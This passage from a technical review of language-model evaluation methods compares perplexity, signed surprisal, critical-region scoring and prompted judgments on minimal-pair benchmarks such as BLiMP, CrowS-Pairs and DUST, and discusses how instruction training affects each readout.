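| Agreement (BLiMP) | 1,000 | grammatical / ungrammatical | "Katherine can't help herself" / "himself" |
| Animacy (BLiMP) | 1,000 | meaningful / nonsensical | "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" / "picture" |
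| Ambiguity (DUST) | 2,097 | ambiguous / unambiguous | "the tree … it" / "the trees … them" |
| Stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 1,286 | stereotype / counter-stereotype | "The poor are really ignorant …" / "The rich …" |

In all four tasks, the pivotal tokens accounted for more of the difference in perplexity than other tokens did. Their share was almost all of the difference on DUST, but at most about 50% on agreement, animacy and stereotypes. Sentence-final periods accounted for a noticeable part on agreement and stereotypes and a small part on animacy. Accuracy and pivotal share did not correlate, so a model could do well on a task without the difference being concentrated on the words that were supposed to produce it. Prins and colleagues conclude that the pivotal tokens influence the models but never fully explain the shifts in perplexity, and that the models also rely on heuristics other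 than the expected linguistic cues.

The limit of 50% may come from the measure. The normalized proportion averages over the pivotal tokens, so if two tokens together account for the whole difference, the value is at most 0.5. Agreement, animacy and stereotype pairs usually have two pivotal tokens, one in each sentence. Most DUST pairs differ by an added word or phrase, such as "cash", which is often a single token, so the maximum there can be 1. DUST is also the only task on which the measure reached the full difference. Prins and colleagues plot the normalized proportion for the nonsense words and appear to use it for the other tasks too. If they do, a value of 0.5 on an agreement pair means that "herself" and "himself" account for the whole difference, and the plain proportion would be 1.

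The ceiling doesn't account for every shortfall, since the normalized proportion peaked at about 0.6 even for the nonsense-word pairs, which have one pivotal token. But for the three tasks with a limit of 50%, we can't conclude that half of the difference comes from elsewhere until someone reports the plain proportion.

The missing correlation with accuracy is also less surprising than it looks, because the share ignores the direction of the difference. Prins and colleagues specify that perplexity at the pivotal tokens should be higher in the *mismatched* prompt, but the share uses absolute differences. If the two columns of perplexities in the six-token table were swapped, the plain proportion would still be 0.80, although the model would now give the mismatched prompt the higher probability and fail. The share measures how concentrated the difference is, so there is no reason to expect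 it to rise with accuracy, which depends on direction.

### Perplexity or surprisal

Prins and colleagues considered surprisal but chose perplexity because they expect the wrong pivotal word to be exceptionally improbable. The reciprocal 1/p turns a tiny probability into a very large number, which is the signal they want to detect. A logarithm would make that number much smaller.

The drawback is that the measure gives unlikely tokens far more weight than likely ones. A token's perplexity is 1/p = exp(S), where S is its surprisal, so a small change ΔS moves perplexity by about (1/p) × ΔS. The same change in surprisal therefore counts a thousand times as much on a token with a perplexity of 10,000 as on one with a perplexity of 10. The table compares two changes between a matched and a mismatched prompt.

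| Probability, matched → mismatched | Perplexity | Absolute difference in perplexity | Difference in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.0002 | 10,000 → 5,000 | 5,000 | −0.69 nats |
| 0.5 → 0.05 | 2 → 20 | 18 | +2.30 nats |

If these were the only tokens that changed, the matched prompt would be five times as probable as the mismatched one. That advantage comes entirely from the second token, because the first token was less probable in the matched prompt. Yet the first token accounts for 99.6% of the difference in perplexity.

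So a high pivotal share may mean only that the pivotal word is rare, and a low one may mean that some other word in the sentence is rarer. This probably affected the nonsense-word control, because perplexity magnifies the instability of the made-up words' probabilities. Token perplexities also don't add up to a prompt's log-probability, so a word's share of their summed differences doesn't measure how much that word contributes to the model's preference for one prompt.

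### Differences that belong on other words

Even if the shares were measured perfectly, a large part of the difference could fall outside the pivotal tokens in a model that uses the right cue, because a changed word alters the predictions for everything after it. In "That ice resembles", for example, the changed word is the verb, but the missing object becomes apparent only at the period. In the two BLiMP paradigms that Prins and colleagues used, the changed word is the last in the sentence, so within the sentence such an effect could appear only on the punctuation that follows. This effect may account for some of the share on periods.

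Moving a sentence from first to second place changes the surprisal of every token in it, for reasons unrelated to the labels. These order effects arise mainly from copying, and Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) measured how strong copying is in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*. In their texts, Mary reads a list of three arbitrary nouns, such as "patience, notion, movie", drinks a cup of coffee, and reads the list again. In fully trained Pythia models with more than 31 million parameters, surprisal on the repeated nouns was nearly 100% lower than at their first appearance. When the second list contained different nouns, surprisal changed by less than 10%.

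A 95% drop in surprisal would take a noun with a probability of 0.001 from 6.9 nats to 0.35, and its perplexity from 1,000 to 1.4. In a labelled prompt, an ordinary shared noun would then add a difference of almost 1,000 to the total in both sentences. This lowers the pivotal share even in a model that uses the labels perfectly. Copying can also raise the share. After "Katherine can't help herself", a model that is repeating the sentence gives "himself" a very low probability whatever the label, so the perplexity of the second pivotal token spikes because the token breaks the repetition.

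Stereotypes are the clearest case in which the evidence lies outside the changed words. In "The poor are really ignorant about how to handle the money", the word "poor" expresses no stereotype, and the claim about money would not be a stereotype if it were made about the rich. The stereotype comes from combining the two, and a model that reads from left to right can respond to it only from "ignorant" onwards. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores the words that the two sentences share. For a pair such as "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend", it adds up the log-probabilities of the shared words, given the names and pronouns. It leaves out the changed words, which are the tokens that Prins and colleagues treat as pivotal, because "John" may be more probable than "Shaniqua" just by being more common.

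*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) makes the opposite choice, scoring the same dataset on the changed words alone because of doubts about how well the original score is calibrated. Researchers therefore disagree about which words are pivotal for stereotypes, and a pivotal share cannot settle the disagreement.

The sentence pairs themselves can also be flawed. Nangia and colleagues had six people, including the writer, check each pair, and kept it if at least three judged it valid and minimally different. One example in their paper compares "People from the Middle East smell strongly of perfumes" with "People from the Canada smell strongly of perfume". The second sentence introduces a grammatical error, "the Canada", and changes "perfumes" to "perfume", so the group is not the only difference. According to *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias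 Measures* (2023), a 2021 review by Blodgett and colleagues found only 3% of the samples admissible, and the *CrowS-Pairs* repository now carries a warning that the data may not be a good indicator of bias. If a model's perplexity differences on these pairs look scattered, flaws in the pairs may be the reason.

A high share also doesn't prove that a model uses the right cue. "Some waitresses" and "some picture" differ in animacy, but also in number, and "some" is much more common before a plural. Even if a model had learned nothing about who can respect Amanda, all of the difference could fall on the final noun. The share shows only where the difference lies, and a word usually carries more than one cue.

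These points leave the conclusion about wrong heuristics unproven, though it may well be true. The evidence is strongest against the assumption that high accuracy is enough, since the experiments give no sign that the pivotal words matter more in the more accurate models.

### Signed surprisal and critical regions

Replacing perplexity with signed surprisal would remove several of these difficulties. For each token, a researcher subtracts the surprisal in the matched prompt from the surprisal in the mismatched one and keeps the sign. By the chain rule, the results add up exactly to the log-probability difference that decides the comparison. The six-token example gives:

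| Tokens | Mismatched minus matched surprisal |
|---|---|
| "runs" and "run" | +0.92 + 0.69 = +1.61 nats |
| "She" in each sentence | −2.30 + 2.30 = 0 |
| "Ungrammatical:" | +0.69 nats |
| Whole prompt | +2.30 nats |

The matched prompt is ten times as probable as the mismatched one. The pivotal words account for 70% of the difference in log-probability, and the second label accounts for the rest. The differences at the two instances of "She" cancel, because one moves out of second place as the other moves into it. Cancellation will seldom be this exact in a real prompt, but adding the differences over both presentation orders helps. Keeping the signs matters as much as taking logarithms, because with absolute differences in surprisal, the two instances of "She" would account for two thirds of the total and the pivotal words' share would fall to 23%.

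Percentages become unreliable when the total difference is small. If the pivotal tokens contribute +5 nats and the rest −4.9, the pivotal share is 5,000%. It is better to report the contributions in nats, with separate figures for the pivotal tokens, the labels, the periods and the remaining words. Using neutral labels, or swapping the labels instead of the sentences, would help here as it does with whole-prompt scores.

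A researcher can also decide beforehand where the evidence should appear and score only that part of the text. Warstadt and colleagues compared two such methods with whole-sentence scores on the parts of BLiMP that allow it. One compares two words after the same beginning, as Linzen and colleagues did with verbs. The other compares the same word after two beginnings, such as "eats" after "The cat" and after "The cats", so the word's own frequency cancels. Both leave out the words after the critical word, which can affect a whole-sentence score. For example, "are numerous" may be a much more common phrase than "is numerous", so a model could prefer "The cats are numerous" to "The cats is numerous" without favoring "are" after "The cats".

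The three methods gave similar results when averaged over many paradigms, but results for single models and phenomena could differ a good deal. Transformer-XL, a 2019 model, did much worse on agreement when whole sentences were scored, which suggests that irrelevant words at the end often reversed a correct preference. GPT-2 did better with whole sentences on pairs that test what a pronoun can refer to, so the words after the critical one can also help.

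Designs with four versions of a sentence get closer to the cause of a difference. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, used them in most of their 34 sets of English tests. One starts from "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb until "found" shows that the child was the one being kicked. The other versions replace "kicked" with "forgotten", which cannot be the main verb here, or add "who was", or do both:

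| Opening | Ambiguous verb | Unambiguous verb |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The child kicked in the chaos | The child forgotten in the chaos |
| With "who was" | The child who was kicked in the chaos | The child who was forgotten in the chaos |

The score is the surprisal of "found" after each opening. It should be highest after the short opening with "kicked", and the choice of verb should matter less once "who was" is present, because those words remove the ambiguity. A model passes an item only if all these conditions hold. The frequency of "found" cannot produce this pattern, because the word is the same in every version, and neither can a general effect of "kicked" or of "who was". Random guessing would pass about 25% of the items across all the tests, compared with 50% for an ordinary pair.

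The same idea carries over to labelled prompts. With the sentence in first place, the label's effect on the pivotal word is

[S("himself" | grammatical) − S("himself" | ungrammatical)] − [S("herself" | grammatical) − S("herself" | ungrammatical)]

where S is the word's surprisal after the label and the words "Katherine can't help". A general preference for either pronoun cancels, as does a label that makes both more probable. A positive result means that the labels favor the right pronouns.

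For a word that the tokenizer splits, *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses only the surprisal of the first piece, while *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) adds up the surprisal of all the tokens in the region. The sum is safer for a word such as "vaporized", because its first piece, "vapor", also begins other words. The critical region also need not be the part that changes. *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021) compares sentences that differ early on and measures surprisal on a later stretch that is identical in all of them. A model that passed such a test would, by the standard of pivotal shares, have responded to the wrong tokens.

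Dividing up the score does not by itself show which cue a model used. To find out, a researcher has to change the cue and observe the effect. *CausalGym* (2024) supports such experiments on grammar by turning an existing set of tests into many minimal pairs whose parts line up. It uses these pairs to compare methods for finding causes inside a model.

### A confident error in a long text

Records of single tokens are also useful because an average over many tokens can hide a serious mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a broad class of transformers, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies a certain string correctly and with near certainty at any length, then for every sufficiently long version there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, even though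 the model's average surprisal on the correct answer is close to zero.

The proof relies on an earlier result that changing one bit in a very long input barely changes the model's output probabilities. The model therefore produces the original string again and gets the changed bit wrong. That one error has a high surprisal, but perplexity averages surprisal over the whole string. If the correct bit had a probability of 0.001, its surprisal would be 6.9 nats, which would double the perplexity of a ten-token text but raise that of a 1,000-token text by 0.7%.

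Veličković and colleagues checked this with a small transformer trained only to copy and with Google's Gemma 3 4B, comparing a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, towards 1,000 bits for Gemma, their average surprisals converged while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes assigned probability to ending its answer early.

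They also show that perplexity can rank models wrongly. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with 70% accuracy and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6. Its average surprisal on the correct answers is 0.63 nats. A model with 80% accuracy that always gives its choice a probability of 0.99 averages 0.93 nats, because when it is wrong, it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01. The more accurate model therefore has the worse perplexity. They also trained a model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a version every 100 steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, versions with lower perplexity answered more accurately (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was +0.31, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities.

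When one model scores two equally long texts, averaging over tokens doesn't change which text ranks higher. A token given a probability of 0.001 lowers a text's summed log-probability by 6.9 nats whether the text has ten tokens or 1,000. But the same difference in summed log-probability produces a smaller perplexity gap in longer texts, so a tiny gap between two long prompts can come from one large difference at a single token or from slight differences at many.

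## Scoring text versus asking the model

Instead of scoring two sentences, a researcher can ask the model which one is correct, as linguists ask native speakers. The model's answers do not always agree with the probabilities it assigns. Asking is the only option for models whose makers do not release token probabilities.

### Three readouts of one judgment

For the pair "The author laughs" and "The author laugh", a researcher can compare the probabilities of the two sentences. The researcher can also put each sentence after a template, such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", and compare the probabilities of the full texts. Because the template is the same in both, its probability cancels, and the comparison depends only on the probability of each sentence given the template. A third method is to ask the model whether each sentence is acceptable and measure the probabilities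 of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). The table gives invented results for one model.

| Readout | "The author laughs." | "The author laugh." |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sentence | −10.6 | −14.5 |
| Log-probability of the sentence after the template | −9.9 | −15.4 |
| Share of "Yes" | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The model passes on all three readouts because the correct sentence always scores higher. But it answers "Yes" to both questions, so anyone reading its answers would conclude that it had accepted an error. Comparing shares within a pair removes the effect of a general tendency to answer "Yes", which Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported in 2023 in the models they tested.

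The framework of Hu and colleagues suggests why a template might help. The gap between the two sentences is log(K/ε), where ε is the error rate, and a text introduced as grammatical should contain fewer errors. If the template lowers ε from 1% to 0.2%, the gap widens by log 5, or 1.6 nats, as in the table. But any opening text gives the model some context for the first word, so measuring how much of a gain comes from the word "acceptable" would require a neutral template for comparison.

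### Early evidence that questions underestimate models

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared probabilities with questions on four tasks.

| Task | Items | Probability readout | Question readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the final word | 606 | "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | "wings" after a question about which word comes next |
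| Choose between words | 395 | "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the" | The same two words after a question that lists them |
| Judge one sentence | 735 | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | "Yes" or "No" for each sentence |
| Choose between sentences | 735 | The same as for judging one sentence | "1" or "2" after a question that shows both |

They asked the model with a short question, with an instruction that cast it as a writing assistant, and with a longer form that put the question after the sentence. They tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models, including davinci2 and davinci3. The probability readout was the best in nearly every case. The two readouts were highly correlated for some combinations of task and question, but the correlation weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word and the question became less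 like plain text.

Part of this advantage comes from how Hu and Levy scored the tasks. In the task of judging one sentence, a model scored by probability only had to rank the two sentences in a pair correctly, while a model asked a question had to answer "Yes" for one and "No" for the other. Every model that was above chance did better on the questions when the prompt showed both sentences. On Chinese minimal pairs, davinci3 did better with questions, scoring about 80% with each of the three questions and about 60% by probability. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimized for English benefits from seeing some Chinese before the sentence it has to score.

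A wrong answer to a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a linguistic generalization. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) explains why this matters most for weak models. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties unrelated to the ability under test. Infants look at an object when they hear its name months before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Similarly, a model asked about grammar must interpret the question and connect its answer to a label such as "1" or "2".

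Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probabilities had a larger advantage over questions in smaller models, on both word prediction and grammar. The grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the Pythia and OLMo families did not follow the pattern. They could distinguish the sentences by probability but were close to chance on the grammar question at every size tested. Training had a similar effect to size. In ten versions of one OLMo model saved during training, the probability of the correct final word of a passage leveled off early when the model simply continued the passage, but kept rising for much longer when the prompt asked for the word.

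### Later models

These studies cover models released up to early 2024. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) repeated the comparison on 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 grammatical minimal pairs and eight questions. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when scored by probability, while those with 70 billion or more did better when asked.

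White and Arase found the same dependence on size in 2026. The smallest Gemma 4 base model scored 77.3% by sentence probability on their regenerated BLiMP pairs but only 52.9% on yes/no questions, which is close to chance. The 31-billion-parameter version scored 77.4% by sentence probability and 81.1% on the questions. Within the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger base model always did better on the questions. The template readout improved every base model's score, raising the average from 76.8% to 79.7%.

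Hu and Levy's ranking no longer holds for large models, but their warning still applies to small base models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues left questions out of their main comparisons because many small models without instruction training cannot answer them.

### Where templates and questions each do better

Ide, Nishida and colleagues compared nine readouts in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*. They averaged each prompted readout over five wordings. The table gives BLiMP accuracy for five of them.

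| Readout | Llama-3 | Llama-3 Instruct | Mixtral | Mixtral Instruct | Qwen2 | Qwen2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 79.6% | 77.1% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Template, one sentence | 84.4% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Template, both sentences | 71.8% | 61.8% | 72.1% | 68.4% | 62.7% | 58.5% |
| Choice of A or B | 77.4% | 81.9% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
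| Share of "Yes" | 73.6% | 88.9% | 84.1% | 84.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

Ide and colleagues found that the one-sentence template was more accurate than plain sentence probability for every model, both in English and on a Chinese benchmark, where it was the most accurate method. In English, the share of "Yes" was the most accurate for five of the six models. Showing a model both sentences made it less accurate, whereas it had helped in Hu and Levy's experiments. This is probably because Ide and colleagues compared the share of "Yes" between the two sentences, so their question about a single sentence already had the advantage of a paired comparison.

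The two best readouts make different mistakes. Yes/no questions did better on subject-verb agreement and on what pronouns can refer to, while the template did better on ellipsis and on words such as "every" and "no". Questions also showed almost no token-length bias, with a correlation of −0.02 between a correct choice and the difference in token counts, compared with −0.12 for the template. That seems reasonable, because both answers are single tokens and sentence length does not enter the score directly. Ide and colleagues found that length did not explain the differences between grammatical phenomena.

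White and Arase found large differences of this kind in newer models. With common words, six base models averaged 66.6% accuracy on which verbs can drop their object when scored by probability, and 87.0% when asked directly. On one type of question with a distant gap, they averaged 95.7% by probability and 75.5% when asked. An overall accuracy from either method hides failures that do not occur with the other.

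Combining the readouts therefore helps. When Ide and colleagues took a majority vote over three yes/no predictions and two template predictions, Qwen2 reached 90.2%. That is 1.6 points above the 88.6% for individual human judges, but below the 96.4% for the judges' majority vote. The paper mistakenly describes the 88.6% as the majority-vote figure.

Neither readout did well on pairs whose two sentences contain the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Averaged over the models and both readouts, accuracy was 71.6% on these pairs and 87.9% on the rest. People also found them harder, but the gap was smaller (83.1% against 89.7%). Ide and colleagues suggest that transformers are insensitive to word order, but this cannot be true in general, because the order "water cold" raised surprisal in the experiment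 by Leivada, Montero and colleagues. The pairs also differ from the rest in grammar, and some are complex questions that may be hard for other reasons. Testing models on simple sentences with their words shuffled would help to separate the effect of word order from these other difficulties.

### Do answers report the probabilities?

In Song and colleagues' experiments, models' answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25. If the answers were reports of those probabilities, the two would agree on every pair. For example, if both were right on 85% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs. With a κ of 0.25, they would agree on only about 81%.

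Song and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from different random starting values. Models trained on similar text resemble each other, so a model's answers may match its own probabilities simply because they match those of any similar model. The answers did not predict the model's own probabilities better, either for grammar or for choosing the next word, and the result was the same for large models alone. Song and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge sentences on request is real but separate from what determines its probabilities. They acknowledge that larger or closed models might behave differently.

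### The multiple-choice test in DUST

Wildenburg and colleagues also asked three base models directly which of two sentences, A and B, is more underspecified, using the question from Wildenburg's thesis. They presented each DUST pair in random order and instructed the models to output only the letter. The last column is calculated from their rounded accuracies.

| Model | Answered "A" | Answered "B" | Other output | Accuracy | Accuracy on valid answers |
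|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 696 | 638 | 789 | 31% | about 49% |
| OPT-13B | 2,105 | 18 | 0 | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 888 | 1,138 | 97 | 48% | about 50% |

No model scored above chance. GPT-2 scored lower only because some of its outputs were neither letter. OPT answered "A" in 2,105 of 2,123 cases, so we can learn almost nothing from its accuracy about whether it could distinguish the sentences.

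Wildenburg and colleagues see this as support for using perplexity, but their test relied on generated text, which discards the most information. If a model favors "A" by 3.5 nats when A is the underspecified sentence and by 2.5 nats when B is, it will always output "A" and score 50%. Song and colleagues instead measured the log-probabilities of both answers and averaged the preference for the correct one over the two orders. In this example, that gives (3.5 − 2.5)/2 = 0.5 nats in favor of the correct sentence. We can't tell from the published counts whether OPT had such a preference.

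The test also left out Flan-T5, the only instruction-tuned model in the main experiment. In the thesis, Flan-T5 scored 71%. Even if length explains part of that score, asking a question worked better than comparing perplexities for the one model trained to answer questions.

Accuracy in DUST's continuation experiment rose as the connecting text became more explicit, which Wildenburg and colleagues found surprising in light of Hu and Levy's results. But the longer connector only changed the text that the model had to predict. The experiment still measured the probability of that text and did not require the model to give a verdict in a separate token. Ide and colleagues' one-sentence template also works this way, and it also improved accuracy.

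### Is a labelled prompt a question in disguise?

A labelled prompt is scored like any other text, and the model never has to produce an answer, but the task is still to classify language. Wildenburg and colleagues designed it to resemble asking people for a judgment, though they note that it is not a direct request for one. To pass, a model must have learned what "underspecified" means and connect the label to the right sentence.

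Ide and colleagues' two-sentence template gives the most direct evidence, because the prompt labels which sentence is grammatical. It begins "The following sentence A is grammatically acceptable while B is not", and the researchers compared the version with the sentences in the correct positions to the version with them swapped. This comparison was the least accurate readout for all six models on BLiMP, 8 to 21 points below plain sentence probability.

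Ide and colleagues attribute this to difficulty with identifiers such as A and B. The design suggests another reason. With one sentence per template, the ungrammatical sentence appears in only one of the two texts, so its low probability counts fully against that text. A labelled prompt contains both sentences in both versions, so this penalty largely cancels, and the result depends mainly on whether the labels influence the model. Ide and colleagues also used only one presentation order, so an order effect could have lowered the scores further.

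Labelled prompts therefore share the main weakness of questions. Li and Kim point out that questioning a model assumes it can make judgments about language, which is a different ability from distinguishing grammatical sentences. A labelled prompt makes the same assumption, although the model doesn't have to turn its judgment into an answer. For a property that affects probability by itself, such as grammaticality, plain sentence probabilities or a one-sentence template are better choices. Underspecification requires some label because both sentences are acceptable, and a failure there calls for the same caution as a wrong answer to a question.

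### Instruction training

Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant by training it further on instructions and examples of good responses. White and Arase tested three large models before and after this training. The table shows accuracy averaged over their three frequency bands.

| Model | Sentence probability | One-sentence template | Share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
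| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-trained | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-trained | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-trained | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

All three models got better at answering questions. White and Arase write that the training consistently lowers accuracy by sentence probability, but in their figures Llama's accuracy rose by 1.1 points. Gemma's fell by 18.5 points and Qwen's by only 1.4, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how the developer trained the model. In Ide and colleagues' older models, the loss was between 0.2 and 2.5 points. White and Arase suggest that a chat model's probability for a bare sentence partly reflects the format of a dialogue, in which isolated sentences like "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" seldom occur.

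The benefit of instruction training for answering questions also depends on model size. The instruction-trained Qwen2.5 7B scored 78.7% on the yes/no questions, below the 81.7% of its base version. Instruction training has mixed effects on other tasks too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compared base and instruction-trained Qwen-3 models on choosing "a" or "an" and on choosing "is" or "are" before a number that the model had yet to write. The base models were slightly better with the articles, and the instruction-trained models were clearly better with the verbs.

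The gap in log-probability between two options can change even when accuracy does not. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), instruction training made models more confident on every benchmark tested, without corresponding gains in accuracy. On one set of school science questions, a Llama model became significantly more confident while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. A larger gap after instruction training is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the contrast better.

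The base version of a model is the safer choice for measuring sentence probabilities. If a developer has released only the instruction-trained version, a low score on a probability-based test should not count against the model until someone has also tried questions in the chat format it was trained on.

### Which models can be scored

Scoring a sentence requires the probability of every token in it, given the tokens before it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute these probabilities. According to UK AISI's documentation, its evaluation software supports perplexity scoring only through vLLM, a program for running open models, and through an Amazon service that relies on vLLM.

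Commercial interfaces have mostly moved away from providing the token probabilities needed to score text. In 2023, OpenAI removed access to the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Its chat models already lacked this access. In 2026, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues reported in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* that the public interfaces they used for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no access to token probabilities. Interfaces change, so researchers should check each model's current documentation before planning a study.

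An interface that returns only the most probable next tokens is enough to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" if both words are on the list. Scoring a sentence this way takes a separate request for each token, and it fails whenever the sentence's next token is not on the list. Improbable words are the most likely to be missing, and minimal pairs often depend on them.

Differences in access also make comparisons between open and closed models harder to interpret. Raimondi and colleagues tested models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level mathematics. They scored the open models by the log-probability of each answer, averaged over its tokens, and had the closed models pick a numbered option. The best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, reached 89.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 90.9%. The 1.5-point gap combines a difference between models with a difference between scoring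 methods, and the two can't be separated using these results. Having the open models pick numbered options as well would have given a fair comparison.

### What one readout can establish

Hu and Levy propose that a model's string probabilities correspond to what linguists call competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, while its answers to questions correspond to performance, which can fall short of that knowledge. Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. People may correct a grammatical slip if they have more time, but a model's next-token probabilities are fixed by its parameters and the preceding text, so Katzir attributes its failures to its competence.

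The newer results are hard to reconcile with treating probabilities as the standard. If sentence probability measured competence, the instruction-trained Gemma 4 31B would be performing 29 points above its competence when asked directly. Both methods are subject to error, the probabilities from word frequency, length and training format, and the answers from the wording of the question and a general preference for certain answers. The table shows what each combination of results supports.

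| Sentence probability | Question | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The model has learned a contrast from text but cannot report it in this form, as is common in small base models. |
| Fail | Pass | The model can classify the sentences on request. Frequency, length or instruction training may be hiding the contrast in its probabilities. |
| Pass | Pass | Two readouts with different weaknesses agree, which is the strongest evidence of the four. |
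| Fail | Fail | The model may lack the knowledge, if it passes control tasks on both readouts. |

A model that answers questions about a rule correctly may not follow it when writing, because its answers and probabilities agree only weakly. The model may also have memorized the answers from its training data, since BLiMP has been public since 2019 with the correct ones marked. White and Arase's newly generated pairs reduce this risk, so the instruction-trained Gemma's 88.3% on them is better evidence than a similar score on BLiMP.

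A model that assigns higher probability to the correct sentence may still fail to find or explain an error when a user asks. Someone choosing a model to correct essays should therefore test it with questions, even if it does very well on probabilities. Researchers studying what a model learned from ordinary text should start with a base model's probabilities, and treat a failure as provisional until the model also fails with a one-sentence template and a yes/no question.
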